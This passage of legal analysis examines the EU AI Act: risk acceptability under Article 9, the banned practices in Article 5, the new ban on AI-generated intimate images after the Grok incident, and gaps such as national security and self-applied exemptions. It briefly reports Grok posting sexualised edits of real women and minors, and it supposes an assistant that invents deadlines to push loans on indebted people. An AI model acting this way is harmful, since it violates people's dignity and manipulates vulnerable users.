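The argument also assumes that one can tell from a system's function whether it violates rights. Sometimes one can, but more often the answer depends on who uses the system, on whom and with what legal authority. Software that evaluates evidence could help free an innocent person or convict one, and its provider will not know the details of either case.

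Such a system could therefore pass. Under the strict interpretation, an assessor could reject particular software for excessive harm, such as a version that published each viewer's name and emotions, but not on the ground that emotion recognition is objectionable in general. Under the lenient interpretation, even a rejection for excessive harm might not stand if the provider could show that no design change would reduce the harm.

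### Who decides what is acceptable

Article 9 requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" but doesn't specify who judges it. For most listed uses, the provider does, since it carries out the whole assessment. A notified body may review the decision for biometric systems, and market surveillance authorities can challenge it later. Smuha and Yeung question whether companies should make this decision at all, because the people who bear the risk may see it very differently. For example, a studio might find it acceptable that 5% of viewers feel spied on, though those viewers might disagree.

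Article 9 also lacks a measure of acceptability. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* tries to supply one by drawing on proportionality and a principle from safety regulation, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In British law, an employer has to keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This works well for guards on machinery, but ALARP alone doesn't establish whether an activity is worth the risk that remains. British safety regulators therefore treat some risks as intolerable, however much it would cost to reduce them. Someone would have to set a similar upper limit for AI.

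The planned standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, is still in preparation. The final version could require providers to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance and apply them consistently, without specifying those criteria itself. ISO 14971, the established standard on risk management for medical devices, works this way. A similar standard for AI would make it harder for providers to adjust their criteria after seeing the results, but a provider that set lenient criteria could still meet it.

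### An illustration of accuracy and harm

A simple model with invented figures shows why this matters for the accuracy tests in a conformity assessment.

Suppose a system makes one judgement about each of N people and gets a proportion e of them wrong. Each error causes m units of harm, and each correct output causes c units. Total harm is then:

H = N[e·m + (1 − e)·c]

The first term is harm from malfunction, and the second is harm from correct operation. Suppose N is 10,000, m is 5, and the developers cut the error rate from 10% to 2%.

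| Harm per correct output (c) | Total harm at 10% errors | Total harm at 2% errors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 1,000 | −4,000 |
| 3 | 32,000 | 30,400 | −1,600 |
| 6 | 59,000 | 59,800 | +800 |

Cutting errors by four-fifths cuts total harm by four-fifths if correct outputs are harmless, but by only 5% if each correct output causes 3 units of harm. If a correct output causes more harm than an error, the more accurate system does more harm in total.

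The reason is clearer if the formula is rearranged:

H = N[c + e·(m − c)]

When the error rate falls by an amount d, total harm changes by −N·d·(m − c). Harm therefore falls if an error is more harmful than a correct output (m > c), stays the same if they are equally harmful, and rises if a correct output is more harmful (c > m). The last case could apply to software that identifies peaceful protesters for a government that imprisons them. A bystander wrongly identified by the software might spend a night in a cell, while a correctly identified protester might spend years in prison.

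Even when accuracy helps, it cannot bring total harm below N·c. In the middle row that limit is 30,000 units, so the system with 2% errors has already achieved most of the possible improvement. Better accuracy may also attract more customers. Harm per person in that row falls from 3.2 to 3.04 units, but total harm will rise if the number of people grows by more than about 5.3%.

The model treats all errors alike, although wrongly accusing someone and wrongly clearing someone have different consequences, and it uses averages that can hide severe harm to a few people. It also omits benefits. One could subtract the benefit of each correct output from c, but in hiring, for example, the employer may get most of the benefit while applicants suffer most of the harm. Most importantly, the model assumes that a loss of privacy and a wrongful arrest can be measured in the same units, which many human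 rights lawyers would reject.

Still, the model helps locate the gap in the assessment. Accuracy tests measure e, and Article 9 requires the provider to consider m. Under the lenient interpretation of Article 9(3), the provider can leave out any part of c that it cannot reasonably reduce.

### Whether assessors should judge purpose

One remedy would be for assessors to estimate c and refuse a certificate when it is too high. The main objection is that voters can hold legislators, but not notified bodies, accountable for such decisions.

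Smuha and Yeung would reply that legislators have already given much of this power away. They describe the Act as "meta-regulation", in which the law sets broad objectives and companies design their own internal controls to meet them. A company that declares a risk to fundamental rights acceptable has made a political judgement, even if it treats the decision as quality management. This is a good criticism of the word "acceptable", but a weaker argument for letting certifiers judge purpose, since they have no better mandate than the companies. It would make more sense for legislators or public authorities to define what is acceptable.

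Supporters of the separation also value predictability. A company needs to know whether it can sell a product before spending years developing it, and notified bodies in different countries could easily disagree about whether reading audiences' emotions is decent. However, it is already hard to predict how terms like "appropriate" and "acceptable" will be applied. Smuha and Yeung contrast the AI Act with data protection law, where public authorities publish guidance on vague terms and usually consult on drafts first. The Commission has now done this for the classification of high-risk systems and could do the same for acceptable risk. A published rule that certain harms are always unacceptable would be at least as predictable as the present wording.

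The argument that companies know their products best is harder to answer. Engineers can test emotion recognition software in a dark cinema, but they have no special insight into whether test screenings should use it. In 2003, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer developed the classic account of management-based regulation, using examples such as food safety. They argued that it makes sense for companies to plan their own controls when the companies differ widely and regulators would struggle to measure the results. A food manufacturer knows better than an inspector where bacteria might get into its production line, and everyone agrees that the bacteria should stay out. The makers of emotion recognition software also know their product best, but people disagree about whether its purpose is acceptable, and the makers have money at stake in the answer. Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning therefore supports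 letting companies choose technical controls much more than it supports letting them decide which purposes are acceptable.

Critics of the separation object to treating rights as risks. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the legal scholar Margot Kaminski argues that describing harms as risks is a choice that brings with it the assumptions and shortcomings of risk regulation in other fields. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, draws on work by Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit, who see the AI Act as a mix of product safety law and rights protection. Product safety law deals with risks that can often be quantified, such as the chance that a lift will fail. Meding explains that fundamental rights cannot be quantified, and lawyers have to weigh them case by case under a proportionality test.

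Weighing rights also involves trade-offs. Meding notes that even the right to non-discrimination is not absolute, and that legislators must balance it against other rights, such as freedom of expression. A rights lawyer, like a safety engineer, would therefore allow some systems that do harm.

Under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, any limitation on a right must respect the essence of that right and be necessary for a legitimate aim. A lawyer applying this test must consider a system's purpose before asking how well it works, and no gain in efficiency can justify destroying the essence of a right. By contrast, an engineer following Article 9 can take the provider's purpose as given and work on the risks. The critics are right that Article 9 leaves out part of what the Charter test requires. But that does not mean certifiers should apply the Charter test, particularly since lawyers disagree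 about how far the Charter binds private companies such as film studios. Public authorities and courts already apply that test, and they can hear from the people affected.

The last argument against the separation is that calling a use high-risk makes it look legitimate. Smuha and Yeung observe that by banning emotion recognition systems only at work and in education, legislators permitted such systems elsewhere "despite their deeply problematic nature". A company selling them to shops or studios can now present compliance as a mark of approval. Legally, listing a use as high-risk does not make it lawful, but few customers are likely to learn this. How much legitimacy a listing adds is an empirical question, and people may be no more impressed by a CE marking on an AI system than by one on a household appliance. If they are more impressed, the company could state in its sales material that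 nobody has assessed whether audiences ought to have their emotions read, though it probably would not want to.

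## The list of banned AI practices

If the film-screening company started selling its software to employers for monitoring their staff, it would break the ban on emotion recognition at work in Article 5 of the AI Act. No assessor could approve the software for that use, however accurate it was or complete the company's documents were. Legislators left companies to judge which risks are acceptable under Article 9, but made that judgement themselves in Article 5. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic chapter, calls this a "top-down approach to risk".

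According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), the banned practices violate fundamental rights and EU values "by their inherent nature". That is a judgment about whether a purpose is permissible, and the requirements for high-risk systems mostly do not involve such judgments. But the list is short, and most of the bans apply only under certain conditions.

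### The eight original bans

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) contained eight bans, which have applied since 2 February 2025.

| Practice | When the ban applies | Exceptions in Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and deception | The system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour, or aim to, and significant harm is at least reasonably likely | None |
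| Exploiting vulnerabilities | The system exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same distortion and likely harm | None |
| Social scoring | The system rates people on their behaviour or personality, and the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment | None |
| Predicting individuals' crimes | The prediction depends solely on profiling or personality traits | Supporting a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime |
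| Scraping faces | The system collects facial images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV for a facial recognition database | None |
| Emotion recognition | The system infers emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Sensitive biometric categorisation | The system uses biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data |
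| Real-time remote biometric identification | Someone uses it for law enforcement in a publicly accessible space | Searching for certain victims, preventing specific threats and finding suspects of certain crimes |

Most of these bans cover selling a system, putting it into service and using it, so they bind both providers and deployers.

The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities depend heavily on consequences. They can cover a practice because of either its aim or its effect, whereas the bans in Texas depend on intent. Suppose a shopping assistant learns by trial and error that it sells more loans to people in debt when it invents a deadline. Even if its provider never intended this, the ban could apply if the borrowers are likely to suffer significant harm. If the assistant used the same trick to sell phone cases, the harm would probably be too small. The Commission also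 excludes lawful persuasion from the ban.

The social scoring ban involves a judgement about proportionality. A council that moved families down the waiting list for nursery places because of unpaid parking fines would be using data from an unrelated context. A bank that refuses a loan because the applicant has defaulted on three others is using related data, and its response is probably proportionate. Someone has to weigh the treatment against the behaviour in each case, so even a ban doesn't always settle in advance whether a purpose is permitted.

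The ban on scraping faces is much simpler. It has no harm threshold and applies in every setting, but it covers only indiscriminate scraping, not collecting images of particular people.

The ban on real-time biometric identification is the narrowest in some respects. It covers only live use, so companies can sell the technology, and police may be able to run recorded footage through similar software later. Police can use one of the exceptions only if a national law permits it. They must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system and get authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, although in urgent cases they can start before the authorisation arrives. No other ban in Article 5 lets an outside authority approve a particular use beforehand.

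### Staff, customers and other borderline cases

The Commission's guidelines run to more than 130 pages. They are not binding, but they show how the Commission would draw some difficult lines.

The guidelines would prohibit a call centre from using voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but would treat using it to track customers' anger as high-risk rather than prohibited. Because a phone call contains both voices, the call centre would have to make sure that the software analysed only the customer's.

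The usual justification is that employees and pupils have little power to refuse. That is also true of some people outside work and education, such as asylum seekers at a border.

Employers cannot avoid the ban on emotion recognition at work by calling the monitoring healthcare, because the Commission interprets the medical exception narrowly and excludes general stress monitoring from it. An employer that uses emotion recognition at work breaks the law even if the supplier's terms of use forbid it, because "use" under the bans includes any misuse, even if nobody could have foreseen it.

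Police may not use personality profiles alone to rank residents by how likely they are to offend, but the Commission generally considers crime predictions about places to be outside the ban. The distinction between people and places is reasonable for a district of 50,000 people but less convincing for a single block of flats. Predictions about companies and administrative offences are also outside the ban.

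The Act does not apply to research and testing before a product reaches the market, so a company may experiment with manipulative techniques in its laboratory. This exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The Commission gives the example of a municipality that recruits volunteers to test facial recognition in the streets during carnival. The municipality has to comply with the Act unless it uses one of the Act's special arrangements for supervised testing.

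### Who applies the list before launch

Before a launch, the provider checks its own product against the list. No authority has to approve its conclusion, and neither the internal control procedure for high-risk systems nor assessment by a notified body includes a separate check against Article 5. A notified body would presumably object if the documents openly described a banned purpose, but most systems are never assessed by one.

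A provider must record its reasons when it claims an exemption from the high-risk rules, but Article 5 does not require it to record why it thinks its software is not banned, even though a possible ban is more serious. The provider also has an interest in concluding that its software is allowed, particularly in borderline cases. A sensible provider would write down its reasoning anyway, since it may have to explain it to an authority later.

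The Commission expects providers to keep monitoring and updating their systems after launch so that the systems do not become prohibited practices. It divides responsibility between providers and deployers according to which is better placed to prevent the practice.

### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine for breaking a ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million.

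For small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower of the two figures applies, as Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The Digital Omnibus extended this treatment to slightly larger companies, known as small mid-caps, but not for breaches of Article 5. As a result, two companies that each have a turnover of €50 million can face very different maximum fines for such a breach. If one has 240 employees, it counts as a medium-sized enterprise and its maximum is €3.5 million. If the other has 260 employees, its maximum is €35 million, or 70% of its turnover. Fines must be proportionate, so an authority would be unlikely to impose the full amount, but the difference is still hard to justify.

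According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the enforcement rules apply from 2 August 2026, 18 months after the bans took effect. When the report came out in May 2026, member states were still designating their authorities, and the Commission found little practical experience with the bans. In its announcement of the newest ban in December, the Commission warned providers about the maximum fines but did not mention any fines under the older bans.

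Among the authorities involved, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) names the member states' market surveillance authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the arrangement as "highly fragmented and decentralized". A company selling the same product in several countries could face different interpretations of "significant harm" from their authorities.

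The Omnibus reduces this problem for some large companies. The Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Its officials can inspect a company's premises, question staff, demand access to the system and order changes. The Office can also impose fines, plus periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company obstructs an investigation or ignores certain decisions. It must publish its decisions on breaches, which should eventually give other companies precedents to follow.

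### The ban on intimate images and child abuse material

The newest ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The European Union added it to Article 5 as two points, one on intimate images and one on child sexual abuse material, so some lists have ten bans and others nine.

The point on intimate images covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video, audio or similar material to show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Intimate parts include genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The person must look realistic but the scene need not, so a lifelike nude of a politician on the moon would count, while a cartoon of the same politician would not. The ban does not apply to using AI to brighten an existing intimate photograph or change its background, because the edit doesn't expose any more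 of the person.

An online guide to the Act, also called *Prohibited AI Practices*, claims that no consent, assessment or documentation can make a listed practice lawful. That is wrong for intimate images, because consent determines whether they are legal. A company may sell a system that makes explicit images of consenting adults, but under the recitals it should have a reliable way to collect and prove their consent.

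The ban on child abuse material does not depend on consent, and it takes its definition from a 2011 EU directive. It has an exception for cases where national law gives someone a right to handle the material. The recitals mention police investigations and testing to check that a system does not produce it. Without this exception, a company might break the law by testing its own system for compliance.

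### When safeguards determine legality

Almost any powerful image generator could produce such material if nothing stopped it, so a ban on every capable system would cover much of the industry. Legislators therefore limited the ban in a new paragraph, Article 5(1a). A provider may not sell a system if the system's intended purpose is to generate the material. It also may not sell one that meets both of these conditions:

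- The system's design or capabilities make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the material reliably and to correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about.

Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material. A designer who uses a poorly protected image generator to draw furniture does not break it, and neither does one who produces a prohibited image by accident.

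The table shows how this works for providers.

| System | Legal to sell? |
|---|---|
| An app for undressing people in photographs without their consent | No, whatever its safeguards |
| A general image generator that readily undresses people and has no filters | No |
| The same generator with adequate filters and a way to deal with reported misuse | Yes |
| A generator that can undress people only after significant technical modification | Yes |

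The two general generators that readily undress people could share the same underlying model and stated purpose. Only their safeguards differ, and these determine whether the provider may sell the product, so process compliance is part of the test of permissibility for these systems.

This weakens the distinction between process compliance and permissibility of purpose, though it doesn't abolish it. Legislators have already decided that nobody may make this material, so a provider does not have to weigh the benefits of generating nude images of strangers against the harm. The provider has to determine whether its safeguards are good enough to prevent that use, which is mostly a technical question that assessors know how to answer. However, the Act does not require the provider to consult an assessor.

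The recitals suggest suitable safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and letting people report abuse. They do not specify how well these must work. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, but the recitals also accept those that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. If users make a million attempts and a filter stops 99.9% of them, the system still produces 1,000 images. That is far fewer than it would produce without a filter, but probably no one would call it reliable prevention.

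The standard will also change over time. According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. A generator that is legal in 2026 could therefore become illegal a few years later because other companies develop better filters, even if its own work as well as before. This is unusual for a ban on a purpose and more like how product safety rules develop.

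Safeguards are particularly difficult to fix in models that anyone can download, because the provider cannot update copies that users have already downloaded. A provider that runs its model on its own servers can block a new way around the safeguards within hours. Under the recitals, which corrections are reasonable depends partly on how the provider distributes its system. The recitals do not specify how much technical work it must take to remove the safeguards for the removal to count as a "significant" modification.

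### From the Grok images to the ban

The case that drew most attention to the problem involved Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok posted the results publicly, and some showed minors. In January 2026, xAI restricted the feature, and the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

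The AI Act was of little use against systems that digitally undress people in photographs. The Commission had concluded that the existing bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities did not cover them. Those bans concern systems that lead people into harmful behaviour, but these systems can alter a woman's photograph without influencing what she does.

Legislators could fill the gap through the Omnibus, which the Commission had already proposed on 19 November 2025. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament responsible for the Omnibus there, led the effort to add the ban, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. The European Union adopted the Omnibus on 8 July 2026, and the ban took effect nearly five months later, about eleven months after the first wave of Grok images.

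Eleven months is fast for EU legislation, and the change would probably have taken much longer if legislators had needed to start a new amendment from scratch. But the problem was older than the scandal. The Commission found reports of sexual deepfakes among AI incidents recorded between January 2024 and May 2025, and several respondents to its consultation raised the subject in the summer of 2025. Counting from May 2025, the delay was 18 months.

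The new ban would also miss many of the Grok images. The recitals exclude realistic pictures of partly undressed people if the pictures do not reveal intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity. Editing a colleague into a bikini is therefore outside the ban, however humiliating the result. The ban might cover images of people in transparent clothing. xAI would have struggled to argue that further safeguards against those images were unreasonable, since it introduced some within weeks.

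On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to request information from Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about what they are doing to stop these apps from spreading (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*). Victims and organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

The AI Act may be harder to apply to individual users because it exempts deployers from its obligations when they use a system for purely personal, non-professional activity. The Commission's guidelines do not count criminal activity as purely personal. A teenager who uses AI at home to make a fake nude image from a classmate's photograph could therefore be covered by the ban if national criminal law forbids this. Prosecutors would be more likely to use the criminal law itself.

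### The annual review

Article 112 requires the Commission to consider once a year whether the list of bans needs to change. The Commission can add high-risk uses itself, but for bans it can only report to the Parliament and the Council and propose legislation.

The first review came out on 20 May 2026, nearly 22 months after the Act entered into force. The Commission looked for practices that undermine EU values or fundamental rights but are not covered by the current bans or fully addressed by other EU laws.

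The Commission consulted member states, most of which saw no need to change the list when their representatives met in May 2025. One suggested banning AI systems for developing malware. The Commission thought existing cybersecurity law probably covered the risk but promised to monitor it. The public consultation that summer drew 547 responses, and slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new bans. Most respondents did not want to remove any existing bans.

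The Commission also examined 3,791 incidents from an OECD database. Almost half were outside the AI Act or sufficiently covered by other laws. About 30% deserved closer study, and roughly two-thirds of those, some 760, were relevant to the bans. These figures are a rough guide at best, because the database relies mostly on media reports from around the world and gives only short descriptions.

The review found one potential gap, for intimate images and child abuse material, and legislators adopted a ban that filled it about seven weeks later. The Commission said it would monitor several other practices, including addictive design, AI-assisted scams, and emotion recognition in sensitive settings such as migration. Some scams may already break the ban on manipulation if they cause significant financial harm. The next review was due by the end of 2026.

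### Whether the list is too narrow

Critics who want more bans can point to the exceptions. Police may not use AI to identify people in a crowd in real time, except when searching for certain suspects. They may not predict crimes from personality profiles alone, but may use profiles together with verifiable facts linked to a crime. Employers may not use AI to read workers' emotions, but border guards may use emotion recognition if other laws permit it. The Act also doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

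Some exceptions are easy to defend. Most people would probably want police to use facial recognition to find a kidnapped child, and the requirement for prior authorisation gives some protection against abuse. Lawmakers also have good reason to leave a practice to other laws that already cover it. Fraud is illegal with or without AI, so a second ban might add little beyond another authority to enforce it.

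The Commission's argument about emotion recognition in migration is much weaker. Its review rejected an immediate ban because there was no empirical evidence that the high-risk requirements would fail to protect people's rights. Those requirements do not apply until December 2027, so nobody could have produced evidence that they fail to protect people or that they succeed. The Commission could reasonably say that it wants to wait for evidence, but people at the border bear the risk in the meantime.

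The intimate-image case also supports the critics. The Commission had reports of victims, the practice had few defenders, and a suitable bill was already before the Parliament. A harmful use with powerful customers and no public scandal would presumably take longer to get onto the list.

### Whether the list is too vague

Companies, by contrast, worry that they cannot tell what the list covers. "Significant harm", "disproportionate" treatment and "adequate" safeguards are matters of judgement, and *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that authorities must assess each case individually. Fines can reach 7% of turnover, so a cautious company might abandon a useful product because it resembles a banned one.

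Therapy chatbots show how this could happen. The Commission thinks the most harmful ones may fall under the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities. A chatbot that is not a medical device may well have no high-risk requirements to meet. Its maker then faces either the Act's highest fines or fairly light disclosure rules, and which of these applies may depend on whether an authority considers the harm to a few distressed users significant. A responsible developer might find this uncertainty more discouraging than a detailed list of requirements.

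Guidance has also come late. The Commission published its first guidelines two days after the original bans took effect. It published draft guidelines for the new ban on the day that ban took effect, and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. Meanwhile, providers of image generators have to decide whether their filters are adequate.

Supporters of the bans can reply that the Act protects research, and that the recitals on intimate images expressly allow companies to develop the underlying technical capabilities. They can also cite the Commission's consultation, in which companies were the largest group of organisations and most respondents did not ask for any ban to be removed. This is modest evidence, because people rarely defend practices such as manipulating customers in public, and the Commission counted respondents who made no comment as satisfied with the list. But there is also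 no good evidence that the bans have widely discouraged research or development.

The ban on manipulation was vague enough to worry makers of chatbots, yet the Commission could not apply it to software that digitally undresses strangers. Vague wording is usually defended as a way to cover abuses that nobody foresaw, but it did not work in this case. The new ban on intimate deepfakes is more specific, and its recitals give examples of what it does and does not cover, from virtual clothes fitting to mammograms. Legislators could usefully do the same for manipulation and social scoring, where companies have much less guidance.

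## Harmful systems outside the bans and the assessment

The AI Act limits when police may use live facial recognition to scan the faces in a crowd. It does not apply to an intelligence service that scans the same crowd with the same software for national security purposes. Harmful systems can therefore escape both the bans and the conformity assessment through gaps other than the exceptions within the bans. Legislators left most of these other gaps deliberately, though one or two look like mistakes.

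### Military and national security uses

Article 2(3), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes from the Act systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This applies to any type of organisation, so the exclusion also covers a system that a private contractor uses to analyse faces for an intelligence service.

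The legal reason for excluding military and national security systems from the AI Act is that the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states. Recital 24 of the Act adds that international law is a more suitable framework for AI in warfare. This division of labour is fairly sensible for weapons, since a market surveillance authority that normally deals with hiring software would be poorly suited to inspecting missiles.

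The exclusion is harder to defend for surveillance. The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only military systems. National governments added national security during the negotiations, so that exclusion was a political bargain. Digital rights groups objected that the treaty did not require such a broad exclusion. They had some support from *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a telecoms data case in which the EU Court of Justice held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security.

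Critics also worry about tools with more than one use, a problem that the word "exclusively" partly solves. Under Recital 24, a company that sells the same facial recognition software to the army and the police must comply with the Act, and so must a police force that borrows a military system.

Whether the Act covers counterterrorism is less clear. Its definition of law enforcement includes preventing threats to public security, and the ban on live facial recognition has an exception for terrorist threats, so legislators evidently expected the Act to cover some counterterrorism. But a government could describe the surveillance of a protest movement as a national security matter, and the authorities that enforce the Act might never hear about it. The Act does not define national security. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that the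 Commission's guidelines on the bans do define it, but the guidelines are not binding. A court could reject the government's description if someone found out about the surveillance and sued.

### Research and private life

A European university could train a classifier to guess people's sexual orientation from photographs, as two Stanford researchers did in 2017. Selling the classifier for that purpose in the EU would break the ban on sensitive biometric categorisation. But Article 2(6) excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, along with their output.

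This is another division of labour, since data protection law still applies and universities usually have ethics committees. Scientists also need to study harmful technology to warn people about it. The risk increases if the university publishes the trained model. The Act's open-source exemption does not cover systems that fall under a ban, but a system counts as made available on the market only if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and a free academic release may not be one. An employer who then used the model on job applicants would break the ban.

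The exclusion for private life is narrower. If a man runs voice analysis software on calls with his wife to find out whether she still loves him, he has no obligations under the Act, but the company that sold him the software does, because emotion recognition is high-risk. Legislators left his conduct to data protection, privacy and criminal law. Few people would want officials to inspect how they use products at home, although his wife might want this use inspected.

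### Uses and products missing from the lists

The European Commission's draft guidelines describe Annex III as exhaustive, so a use it doesn't list is not high-risk under that annex, however much harm it does. One of the Commission's examples is an accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering. The firm has a legal duty to look for money laundering and acts on its own behalf rather than for the police, so its software does not count as law enforcement. The firm might report a client whom the software wrongly flags to the authorities, and it generally may not tell the client about the report.

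Some omissions depend on fine distinctions. The list includes pricing life and health insurance but not home insurance. Software that follows a suspect through a city by comparing their face with a database counts as biometric identification, but software that follows the suspect's red scarf does not, even though the suspect may notice no difference while wearing the scarf.

The Commission defends the short list as targeted and proportionate, and requiring a full assessment of every program that sets a price would be unreasonable. Financial supervisors already deal with money laundering and insurance. But the list omits tracking people by a scarf because of how biometric data is defined, not because anyone judged this kind of tracking harmless.

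The Commission can correct omissions like these fairly quickly, as long as the new use belongs to one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. Once it adopts an addition, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The Commission must also review the list every year.

The rules for regulated products leave a more worrying gap. AI in a product becomes high-risk only if the law on that product requires an outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues point out that EU law does not require one for most custom-made medical devices. Their example is custom-made software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, where a mistake could kill the patient. The AI in such software escapes the high-risk rules because of an exception that legislators probably wrote without AI in mind.

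This looks like an oversight, and one that is hard to excuse, since commentators had raised the general problem when the Act was still a draft. Recital 64 acknowledges that product laws may not deal with risks specific to AI. The EU's machinery law offers a partial model for a fix, because it requires an outside assessment of machine-learning components that change their own behaviour and perform safety functions.

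### The exemption that providers apply to themselves

A listed system must meet one of four conditions to qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption. The examples in the table come from the Commission's draft guidelines.

| Condition | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents in fixed folders | Labelling them "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
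| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones | Doing the same for hiring while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics |
| Preparatory task | Finding the relevant legal provisions for an official | Recommending how to decide the case |

The recruiters' example does not qualify because it involves profiling, the automated evaluation of people's personal characteristics. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A provider also cannot qualify by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules or simply adding a human to the process.

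Article 6(3) refers to systems that pose no significant risk, but under the Commission's interpretation the provider doesn't assess the risk separately. A system that meets one of the conditions may count as posing no significant risk even though some risks remain.

Another of the Commission's examples is software that detects incomplete forms so that an office can return them to applicants. This could qualify as performing a narrow procedural task. If an office receives 50,000 applications and the software wrongly flags 2% of them as incomplete, 1,000 people get their forms back. Some may miss a deadline, which for them is much the same as a refusal. The Commission does want providers to interpret the conditions narrowly and to exclude systems that materially influence decisions. An authority could therefore decide that this software does not qualify, but the provider makes the first decision.

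The provider must document that decision before launch. According to the draft guidelines, the documentation should describe the system's purpose, identify the listed use, explain which condition applies and why, and show that the system does not profile anyone. Authorities can ask for it at any time.

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed abolishing the duty to register exempt systems in the EU database, but the Parliament and the Council restored it. In exchange, they accepted shorter entries, which no longer include a summary of why the provider considers the system exempt or a list of the countries where it is available. The public can still see the system's purpose and the condition the provider relies on for the exemption. Entries for police and migration systems are in a non-public section.

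Under Article 80, market surveillance authorities can reclassify a system, order its provider to comply, and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. These powers are useful only if authorities know which systems to check. Without the summaries, they will have to request the documents to find out which providers have a weak case.

The exemption was a political bargain and was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal. The Commission now defends it as a way to keep the rules proportionate in individual cases, which is reasonable for software that files documents in folders. But the exemption is weak because the company that saves money by claiming it also decides whether it applies.

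### Products that other laws regulate

Annex I of the AI Act divides product laws into two groups. AI in Section A products, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. Section B covers cars, aircraft, trains, ships' equipment and, since the Omnibus, machinery. For these products, the Act mostly leaves the requirements to the product laws.

An emergency braking system might detect adults reliably but often miss children. If cars were in Section A, the manufacturer would have to show under Article 10 that the system's data were sufficiently representative. Because cars are in Section B, any such requirement will depend on future changes to the EU's vehicle rules. Since July 2026, the Commission has had to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under most Section B laws, but Jacobs and colleagues found no timetable for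 including those requirements.

This is mainly a division of labour, and it has advantages. A public authority must approve a new type of car before the manufacturer can sell it, which is stricter than letting the maker of hiring software assess its own product. Vehicle regulators also know more about brakes than an AI authority would. But they may have less experience with biased data, and for now the AI Act doesn't require anyone to check for it in vehicles.

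Article 2(2) lists the few provisions that apply to high-risk systems in Section B products, and Article 5, which contains the bans, is not among them. Read literally, the bans do not cover the AI safety components of a lorry. Legislators can hardly have intended this, although manufacturers have little reason to build banned practices such as social scoring into those components.

Machinery moved to Section B after a political fight. In March 2026, the European Parliament voted 569 to 45 for a position that included lighter AI Act duties for products covered by other laws. Mondaq's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments to the AI Act* reports that the placement of machinery was a sticking point in later negotiations with the Council. Arba Kokalari, who co-led the Parliament's work on the Omnibus, defended the result as a way to reduce duplication. She also described the Omnibus as "pressing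 the pause button on the AI Act", according to The Brussels Times' *EU delays AI rules amid ban on controversial nudifier tools*.

The move may change little. The new rules for machinery must reflect the AI Act's requirements on data, oversight, accuracy, quality management and incident reporting. However, the Omnibus describes them as "health and safety requirements", whereas Article 9 of the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. A warehouse robot with a camera could steer safely around workers while recording which of them walk slowly. If its maker sells it for monitoring staff, it is high-risk under the employment heading anyway. If the recording is only a by-product, the new rules may not require the maker to consider it.

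### Models already on the market

The grace period in Article 111(2) protects older systems until their design changes significantly. Recital 39 of the Omnibus clarifies that it covers the whole type and model, so a company that lawfully sold one unit in time can keep selling others without an assessment.

The table follows an imaginary company that sells CV-sorting software.

| Date | What happens | Must this version comply? |
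|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2027 | The company supplies the first version to a supermarket chain | No |
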